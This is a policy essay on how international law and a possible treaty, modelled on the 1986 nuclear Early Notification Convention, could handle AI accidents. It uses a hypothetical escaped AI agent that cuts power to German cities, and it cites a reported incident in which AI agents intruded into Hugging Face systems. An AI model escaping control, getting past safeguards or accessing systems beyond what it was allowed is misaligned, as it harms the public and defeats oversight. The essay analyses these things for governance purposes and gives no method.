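Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent escapes, gets into software that German grid operators use and cuts off power to several cities for two days. Hospital patients die. The company's logs match the grid operators' logs, so nobody disputes the cause.

The German government could not attribute the attack to the United States merely because the company is American. It would need evidence of government direction, for instance that a US agency had ordered the test and controlled how it ran. Without that evidence, Germany would turn to due diligence and argue that Washington should have foreseen the danger. This would have been difficult before July 2026, when the Hugging Face attack became public. German lawyers would certainly also quote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, the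 chief executive of Anthropic, says he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

A state that foresaw a danger may still have taken reasonable care to prevent it. The United States could point to California's reporting law and its own voluntary arrangements with developers. Germany could reply that voluntary arrangements do not amount to the enforcement and monitoring that the ICJ described in the Pulp Mills case. Either side could make a respectable argument, because there is no agreed standard for which tests, licences or inspections a careful government would require of an AI developer.

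Germany's case would be much stronger if it warned Washington during the attack. If copies of the agent were running in a data centre in Virginia and US officials did nothing, the facts would resemble the Corfu Channel case, because the United States would know about the danger on its territory and have the means to stop it.

Proving causation would be a further difficulty in claiming compensation. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded no damages for this because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by doing its duty. Germany might similarly have to show that better regulation would have stopped the agent.

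Germany might also have no court to hear its claim. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China generally accepts its jurisdiction in advance. An older treaty between the parties might provide that consent, but otherwise Germany could pursue its complaint only through diplomacy.

The grid operators could sue the company instead. Kierans and colleagues note that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. The operators could be paid sooner through a lawsuit than through a claim by one government against another. A lawsuit would also let the US government describe the blackout as a dispute between businesses, much as the Bhopal leak became a case about Union Carbide.

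The agent might be built on an open-weight Chinese model and run by an unknown person on rented servers in Brazil. Brazil could stop the servers once it knew about them, but it would have had no part in building the model. China might have been able to require tests before the model's release, but it could not control the copy running in Brazil. No international court has applied the duty of due diligence to publishing software. Each government could plausibly tell Germany that the other should answer for the accident.

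### What the Soviet Union paid

Chernobyl should have been an easier case, because the state ran the plant and the fallout could be measured. Yet no state brought a claim for damages against the Soviet Union before an international court or tribunal, and the Soviet government paid other states nothing. Some governments, including Britain's and Sweden's, reserved the right to claim but never did. Several compensated their own farmers. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms in 1986 and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

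Claimants had little law to rely on, because the Soviet Union had joined neither of the two treaty systems on nuclear liability. One of these, the Vienna Convention, had few parties at the time, and only two of them had operating nuclear power plants. Moscow also denied that harmful radiation had reached other countries, so every claimant would have had to prove scientifically that it had. States with their own reactors probably did not want to set a precedent that might cost them money later, though this is an inference from their restraint.

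Before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had paid for a smaller nuclear accident abroad. In January 1978 its satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million in 1981. A 1972 treaty already made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, without proof of fault. Under the same treaty, a state can also be liable for a private company's launch. So a government will sometimes pay if it has agreed to do so in advance and the amount is small.

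Clear responsibility can help or obstruct a treaty. It gives other governments a counterpart that can explain the accident, sign an agreement and carry it out. But a government that expects to pay heavy compensation has a reason to dispute the facts, withhold records and avoid negotiations that might look like an admission of fault. If the 1986 conventions had included Austria's demand for compensation, the Soviet Union would have had much more to lose by agreeing.

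The United States could avoid responsibility for an AI accident more easily than the Soviet Union could for Chernobyl, because it could blame the company. To get it to negotiate, other governments might have to offer something like the 1986 arrangement, with rules for future incidents and no judgement on the one that had just happened. A clause stating that notification is not an admission of fault would help.

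Another way to make states less afraid of liability is to place it on the operator, as governments did with shipowners after the *Torrey Canyon*. American law does this for nuclear plants. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, and operators are also liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. The cap makes payment quicker and more certain, but it doesn't limit the damage itself. This approach also requires an insured operator, which is often impossible to find for an open-weight model.

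### What Washington and Beijing stand to lose

The US government has mostly resisted binding rules on AI. In September 2026 President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Earlier that month *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reported that the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch regulation. If a treaty were negotiated in 2026, the United States would therefore start by arguing for less regulation.

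Congress was more worried. The same briefing lists a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act", a response to hacks by rogue models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House not to send them home before the November elections without acting. But that pressure would naturally lead to a national law, since members of Congress can vote for one without waiting for China.

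Opponents of anything stricter usually point to China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He thinks that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their companies' lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, an article listed on Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* page, argues instead that this fear misreads Beijing's capabilities, and compares it to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

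If Amodei is right about the lead, a treaty would appeal to Washington because it would slow both countries. It would appeal less to Beijing if it kept China in second place. In September, Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change of heart in China. Chinese companies also publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, so a rule that made a state answer for every copy of a model developed on its territory would put a heavy burden on China.

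China does have reasons to want some agreement. An escaped American AI agent could damage Chinese hospitals or banks as easily as German ones, and Chinese officials would then want the early warning that Sweden lacked in 1986. American and Chinese interests are probably closest on reporting accidents and furthest apart on limiting development.

Even a duty to report accidents would require states to disclose more sensitive information than its nuclear equivalent. The Soviet Union could report a reactor fire without revealing much about its missiles. A useful report on an escaped agent would have to describe what the agent could do, how it got past its safeguards and perhaps which unreleased model was involved, all of which would interest rivals and hackers. States would find a limit on development even harder to accept, because each would need to check what the others were training. *Treaty-Following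 AI* lists compliance monitoring that states may find unpalatable among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. Governments could leave military AI out of a new treaty, as they left weapons out in 1986, but civilian and military systems may share the same underlying model.

### Companies that ask for limits

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four rival companies publicly supported slower development within nine hours of each other. Amodei published his essay in the morning, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Seven months earlier, Stuart Russell had said that executives wanted to stop but could not do so alone. The four leaders had now said something similar, though they proposed slowing down rather than stopping.

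Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and work out how to verify compliance.

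Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI has done the same, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI also promised to advocate compatible international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. His opposition matters because a limit that leaves out one large developer gives that developer a chance to overtake the others.

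The companies had commercial as well as safety reasons for putting safety first in public. Berkowitz suggests that doing so may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms they did not set. Nuclear states had a similar motive in 1986, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency compendium describes as rebuilding confidence in nuclear safety.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect existing companies.

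Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow development, which reduced the value of what customers were paying for. Their evidence includes the statements of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

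The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because public statements of support are weaker evidence of one than a contract or private messages would be. But the case shows that the second step of Amodei's plan is risky for the companies. Amodei foresaw this risk and wrote that the US government would need to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. State governments might also be able to help. According to another article on the Just Security page, they have the authority to let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

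The plaintiffs do not object if one company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit therefore leaves the companies free to lobby for a treaty. It also makes a treaty more useful to them, since governments can impose limits that competitors cannot safely agree on among themselves. But unlike DuPont, which expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, an AI company has no other product to sell if it must delay its best model. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was setting out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic, both of which are easier to achieve than an agreement with Beijing.

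### Koh and Walton's call to international lawyers

Four days after the executives' statements, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued that the warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor who has held prominent posts in the US State Department, has long worked on how international law applies to new technologies (Harvard Law School, *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, made a similar appeal in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argued that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

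The law of state responsibility supports the call for urgency. If the German blackout happened tomorrow, diplomats would have to argue about what a careful government should have done while trying to restore the power, and each side would favour the standard that suited its case. Governments can discuss such a standard more honestly before they know which of them will be the victim.

The strongest reply comes from an earlier essay, *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, which argues that international law already applies to AI, so a new treaty may not be necessary. States should find out where the existing rules fall short before deciding. Treaties take a lot of time and political will, and the technology may change before one is finished. The essay also warns that states seeking consensus may water down existing standards. A weak AI treaty could then leave an injured state worse off,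 because the other state would say it had done everything the treaty required.

This is a good argument against rushing into a broad treaty, but it does little to justify waiting, because lawyers can already do what the essay recommends and work out how existing law applies. The essay cites the Oxford Process, a series of expert statements on international law in cyberspace that Koh helped to organise, and the Tallinn Manuals, which set out experts' views on how the law applies to cyber operations. Such work has persuaded several governments to publish their own positions. But it has not settled the disagreement over due diligence, and lawyers cannot make the United States or China accept a duty that either considers too burdensome.

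It may be more realistic for lawyers to begin with the narrower task of defining what a government must do in the first hours after it is told by another state that an AI agent on its territory is attacking a power grid or a hospital. Governments could build on the Corfu Channel judgment, any state could be the victim, and they would not first have to agree on who pays.

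## Whether an institution and a ready text exist

After Chernobyl, governments already had an organisation, the IAEA, that could call experts together, and a working draft of each treaty to give them. If an AI disaster happened in December 2026, governments could turn to several bodies that deal with AI, but none has the IAEA's combination of broad membership, technical staff and authority to start a negotiation. They would also find many rules that require companies to report to their own governments, but very few that require governments to inform each other.

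### Who could bring states together

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all five UN regions, who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of the panel's first report because they thought these would politicise its evidence.

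The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can investigate an accident fairly quickly. It published a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping this attack gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. In 1986 specialists waited about four months to hear the Soviet report on Chernobyl. By then the IAEA's experts had already agreed on two treaties, whereas the panel has no power to draft one.

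The Global Dialogue does not negotiate treaties either. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' conclusion that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The second session, the last in the current mandate, is due in New York in May 2027. The new co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a UN review that September. Without a disaster, then, the UN timetable leads to a statement of priorities by September 2027.

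Many people who know how to test advanced models work for national AI institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists ten countries in an international network of these institutes, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, along with the EU's AI Office. China is not on the list. The American institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its staff could help establish what went wrong after a disaster, but technical agencies cannot commit their governments to a treaty.

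The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already produced a binding treaty on AI. Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024) reports that the work began with a feasibility study in 2019, that a drafting committee followed in 2022, and that 57 countries took part in the negotiation. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reports that the Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and that the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it.

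The Council of Europe's AI convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is a poor basis for accident warnings. It was not yet in force in October 2026. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, explains that it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories that month but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification in May. China has not signed.

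The G7 leaders asked for a nuclear convention nine days after Chernobyl, and they could make a similar request after an AI disaster. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. The G7 also has a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention it in their declarations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs that framework and keeps a database of AI incidents, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7.

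China has started its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Brazil and Cuba among the founders and reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies among WAICO's objectives and dates China's proposal to 26 July 2025. Willing states therefore concluded a treaty about AI in less than a year without any disaster,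 but the United States was not among them.

| Body | Members | Main task | Technical staff | Can it draft a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA in 1986 | Most states with large nuclear programmes, including both superpowers | Promote and check civilian nuclear energy | Permanent staff of scientists and lawyers | Yes, its Board could convene experts |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 independent experts | Assess evidence | The experts themselves | No |
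| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss AI governance | None of its own | No, though the General Assembly can start a negotiation |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten countries and the EU in 2024, without China | Test models | Strong | No |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states, with others invited to negotiate | Protect human rights and democracy | Mainly lawyers | Yes |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Co-ordinate policy | OECD analysts | The OECD can, while the G7 can only call for one |
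| WAICO | 29 founders, including China and Russia | Co-operation and access to AI | Still to be built up | Unclear |

The General Assembly is the obvious choice if every state is to take part, but it can be slow. It decided to negotiate a cybercrime treaty in December 2019 and adopted the text five years later. Another possible host is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that administers binding rules on radio frequencies and has a group working on AI testing, so it has both lawyers and engineers. States would first have to agree to give it responsibility for AI accidents, and choosing a forum was one of the things that delayed governments after the Sandoz fire.

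Washington and Beijing might get a treaty sooner by writing a short text themselves and inviting others to sign. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did this in 1963 with the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. After years of failed negotiations, they finished it in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow and then opened it to other states. They had to want the same thing, but they didn't need an institution to convene them.

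### The nearest thing to the nuclear guidelines

The IAEA's 1985 guidelines covered which events a state should report and what it should tell its neighbours. For an AI equivalent, a deadline is the easiest part to supply. Zhang and colleagues report that California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the EU's voluntary code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a treaty could adopt the same principle.

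The major powers also name some of the same dangers. The EU code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. China's AI safety framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. California's law covers similar dangers. Zhang and colleagues also see an emerging consensus on procedures, including rapid incident reports and responses that depend on severity. Agreement is strongest on the most serious events, which a treaty would need to cover.

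Some definitions are also ready. In 2024 the OECD distinguished an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly cause it. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested are a reasonable start for deciding which incidents deserve attention abroad.

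But these are mostly rules for companies or tools for analysts, whereas the 1985 guidelines covered warnings between governments. A reporting code sets out what OpenAI should send to an office in California, but it does not require that office or the US government to warn Germany.

The United States and China came closest to filling this gap in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American government refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government to "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries will speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) points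 out that the summit between the two presidents ended without a formal AI agreement.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the planned US-China channel on 10 November as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

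The channel would connect the two countries with the most AI computing power. The UN panel's first report estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. But after Chernobyl in 1986, the countries most in need of a warning were Sweden, Poland and Austria, and a line between Washington and Moscow would not have helped them.

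### An AI accident convention, article by article

No guidelines between states exist, so the best available model is the Early Notification Convention, which the IAEA adopted in 1986. The table gives an AI version of each article and shows how well the original fits.

| Article | AI version | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Accidents with advanced AI that have seriously harmed another state, or may do so | Needs new definitions |
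| 2. Notification | The state warns every party immediately and sends details soon after | Carries over, with a wider list of recipients |
| 3. Other accidents | States may report accidents with military systems | Carries over, but leaves a larger gap |
| 4. Relay | An office open at all hours passes on warnings | Fails until states choose an office |
| 5. Information | Eight items, adapted to AI | Mostly needs new definitions |
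| 6. Questions | The notifying state answers affected states promptly | Carries over |
| 7. Contact points | Each party names one that is always available | Carries over |
| 8. Monitoring | States without AI developers get help to detect attacks | Needs new definitions and a body to provide the help |
| 9 and 10. Other agreements | Neighbours and rivals may agree on more | Carry over |
| 11. Disputes | Consultation, then arbitration or the ICJ, with a right to opt out | Carries over |
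| 12 and 13. Entry into force | Three states are enough, and others may apply the treaty provisionally | Carry over |
| 14. Amendments | Two-thirds of the parties can adopt a change | Fails for technical definitions |
| 15 and 17. Withdrawal and languages | One year's notice, six equal texts | Carry over |
| 16. Depositary | The UN Secretary-General replaces the head of the IAEA | Carries over with a new name |

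Most of the articles survive, but the ones that do not are the core of the treaty. A first attempt at Article 1 might read:

> This Convention applies to an accident with an advanced AI system that a State Party, or a person or company under its jurisdiction or control, develops, hosts or operates, if the accident has caused or may cause serious harm in another State. An accident occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, or when someone steals its parameters or alters them without permission.

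Because of the reference to companies, which comes from the 1986 text, a government must report an accident even if a private developer caused it, and nobody has to decide first whether the state is legally responsible. The words "may cause" keep the requirement to report before harm occurs, which most of California's reporting rules lack.

"Advanced" is harder to define. The nuclear drafters could list six kinds of facility and activity, but AI systems do not fall into such distinct types. Drafters could presume that a model is advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, as the EU does, which is relatively easy to check. But Belfield treats computing power only as a proxy for what a model can do, and someone could build a dangerous agent from a smaller model. The presumption would therefore work better with a duty to report smaller systems that are causing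 the same kind of harm.

"Serious harm" has no unit of measurement, but neither did "radiological safety significance" in 1986, and negotiators in a hurry would probably accept a similarly vague term again. The state where the accident happened would then be the first to judge whether the term applied. A rule like the one Italy proposed in 1986, which tied notice to a state's own emergency measures, could help. For AI, the trigger would be a developer or government shutting down a model or a data centre to protect people outside the company. Other governments could often see that this had happened, but a company might leave a dangerous system running a little longer to avoid setting off an international alarm.

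The draft leaves out deliberate attacks because a government would not report its own cyber operation, and intelligence services would object to reporting what they knew about anyone else's. But it includes stolen model parameters, because the developer's state would be a victim and have less reason to hide the theft.

### Who warns whom, and how soon

The developer, the data centre and the operator may be in three different countries, so the simplest rule is that each of these states must give notice once it knows of the accident. Duplicate warnings do little harm. In the earlier example of a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in Brazil, Brazil would have to give notice as soon as its authorities found out, and China would not be held responsible for a copy it knew nothing about.

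In 1986 the duty to notify covered states that the accident might "physically" affect. Wind and distance determine which states a nuclear accident affects, but an escaped AI agent can reach any country connected to the internet, and much of its damage may not be physical. An AI convention should therefore require notice to all parties.

An AI convention could keep the word "forthwith" from the 1986 text. But a state has to learn of an accident before it can notify others, so the convention would also need an article with no counterpart in 1986, obliging each party to make developers and large data centres report accidents to it. The Soviet government owned its reactors, so it could hardly claim that nobody had a duty to tell it about accidents there. In the United States, by contrast, the executive order of June 2026 relies on developers who volunteer to give the government up to 30 days'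 access to a model before release, according to Tanner and colleagues.

A treaty that required Congress to pass a reporting law could easily be delayed by several months or fail. Drafters could instead require each government to share whatever reports it receives under existing law. California and New York already collect such reports, so the US federal government would need an arrangement with both states. This approach would be quicker but weaker. For example, the Hugging Face attack did not meet California's reporting threshold, so the state would have had no compulsory report to share.

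If a company takes 24 hours to tell its government and the government takes another 24 to tell everyone else, the warning arrives after two days. OpenAI's agents moved through several of Hugging Face's systems in a single weekend. The convention should therefore let a company's security staff contact foreign defenders directly, before the official notice arrives.

### What the notice would contain

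Article 5 lists eight kinds of information. Seven of them have a usable counterpart for AI.

| 1986 | AI version |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | The same, with the data centres and accounts that the system is using as the place |
| Facility or activity involved | The model, its developer and its operator |
| Cause and likely development | The same, though the cause may take weeks to establish |
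| Amount, composition and height of the release | The number of copies, and the passwords and tools they have |
| Weather and water conditions | No counterpart |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Network addresses and other traces that defenders elsewhere can search for |
| Protective measures | Blocked accounts, changed passwords and software repairs |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | What the system appears to be trying to do |

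In 1986, governments could use weather forecasts to predict where the fallout would go next. In an AI disaster, the closest substitute is a description of the software flaw that an AI agent is exploiting, because every organisation with the same flaw is exposed. But the description would also help criminals until someone repairs the flaw, so the state might have to restrict it for a few days.

The 1986 rule on information sent in confidence could protect trade secrets. A hospital under attack needs to know which traces to look for and which accounts to block, and these details reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The notifying state could restrict details that would interest rivals to affected governments, or withhold them until the emergency was over.

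Confidentiality would work less well between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. The study found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Sharing a list of network addresses requires much less trust than explaining how an unreleased model deceived its developer. A convention limited to the first hours of an emergency would mostly require sharing information of the first kind.

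A treaty could cover military AI with the same voluntary clause that settled the dispute over nuclear weapons in 1986. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which leaves out national defence, is a recent precedent. The gap in coverage would be larger this time, because civilian and military systems may share a model, and a government could avoid its duty to give notice by calling an escaped agent a military one. Drafters could make notice compulsory whenever an accident reaches civilian systems abroad, whoever owns the agent. Defence ministries would probably resist, and negotiators with a five-month deadline would probably give way.

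### The practical articles

The contact points in Article 7 would be the easiest part to set up. Governments already use such arrangements for computer crime. Azertag, Azerbaijan's state news agency, reports that the new UN cybercrime convention establishes a 24-hour network through which states can contact each other. An AI contact point would also need the authority to call a company's chief executive at any hour and order a shutdown, which a police liaison officer may not have.

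The AI version of Article 8, on help with monitoring, would help countries that have no leading developers to detect attacks on their networks. This practical help could give many governments a reason to join a safety treaty. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and governments were the only group to put help with building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

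Negotiators should copy the 1986 rule that three states can bring the treaty into force. The cybercrime convention, by contrast, needs 40 ratifications and then another 90 days. Although the treaty matters little without the United States and China, the three should not have to include them, because either could then prevent it from taking effect for anyone.

The reactor treaty's amendment procedure is too slow for AI. A majority of the parties must ask for a conference, two-thirds of all parties must approve the amendment, and the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. That pace suits reactors, which last for decades. Drafters of an AI treaty could put the definition of an advanced system in a technical annex that the parties review every year.

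### What the broader proposals ask for

Several proposals go much further than early warning. Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would develop from the network of national institutes. The institutes would first test models together and agree on safeguards, then check whether countries were complying, and eventually inspect data centres. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regulatory system. Belfield thinks such institutions may take "years or decades" to build.

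He argues that it is worth trying because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for each type of export-controlled dual-use nuclear equipment. He also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that.

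*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft prohibits it outright. Its main rules are:

- **Training limits.** No one may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need notice to a new agency, which can refuse or pause them.
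- **Chips.** Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, states must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.
- **Outsiders.** States that do not join may not have such chips, and members may act to stop them from developing superintelligence.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The treaty's limit is a twentieth of that, so it would prohibit the industry from training anything close to its current models. The annotations describe the obstacles. The IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it inspections to carry out, and no comparable agency exists for AI. The START treaty on nuclear warheads took nine years of intermittent talks.

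The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits to what AI may do, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human control. More than 200 prominent people signed it. By early December 2026 governments had not concluded such an agreement, and the UN's "common understandings" are not due until 2027. The campaign may still have affected opinion, but it shows that a deadline set by people outside government does not start a negotiation.

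*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is a report by a group of mainly Chinese experts, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh and convened by the World Internet Conference. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations and draws on multilateral governance in other fields. It criticises export controls as zero-sum measures that have failed to stop the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation. Belfield's agency depends on those controls, because access to chips would persuade states to join. People who agree that the world needs an AI agency may therefore disagree about the main incentive for joining it.

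Only the accident convention has a realistic chance of adoption within five months. Governments would share information that they would often want to share anyway, no inspectors would be needed, and companies could continue their work. The other proposals require states to give up something valuable and trust a new organisation to catch cheats. States took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on even general principles of reactor safety.

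If governments started from nothing, the convention would still probably take longer than its nuclear model. They would have to choose a forum and agree on what an AI accident is, two questions that the IAEA had largely settled before 1986. A group of states could do this work now by publishing voluntary guidelines for warnings between governments, as the IAEA did after Three Mile Island. They could propose the guidelines at the Global Dialogue's consultations in 2027, for example, and the American and Chinese officials who set up the incident channel will have to answer many of the same questions. A convention within five months looks possible with such guidelines and support from both countries, but a finished draft could wait as long as the one for chemical accidents did if that support were missing.

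### Whether the IAEA is a misleading model

The leaders of OpenAI proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA in 2023, and many researchers have discussed the idea since. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. Inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

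Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Some of the reviewed works also dispute that AI is impossible to monitor. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checks on AI might become no harder than those that worked for nuclear arms control, if states focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has nothing quite like the release of a trained model's parameters.

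Much of this debate is about weapons and inspections, so it matters less for an accident convention than for an inspection agency. In 1986 the IAEA provided a meeting place, a draft and an office to relay messages, and it did not have to enforce anything or inspect a Soviet reactor. An AI body could provide the same things without being able to monitor software.

The narrow treaty would work less well than the Early Notification Convention. Radiation detectors are likely to expose a state that keeps quiet about a large release, whereas the only evidence of an AI accident may be the developer's logs. Tracking AI chips would not help much, because it can show where companies train large models but not whether a model has escaped. An AI convention would therefore depend more on honest governments, and on companies and employees who are free to speak publicly.

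The history that Hatz reviews also suggests that a shock may not lead quickly to a treaty. For a few years after 1945, governments seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation, and the United States proposed this to the United Nations in the Baruch Plan. One of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object to Belfield's chip agreement for the same reason. The IAEA, which had a much more modest role, was not founded until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Because governments had spent those years arguing, the negotiators of 1986 had an agency they could use.

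## Real and imagined AI events put through the test

Two AI events have alarmed governments in many countries without killing anyone. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Governments responded to both events, but not with a treaty.

### ChatGPT and the Bletchley Declaration

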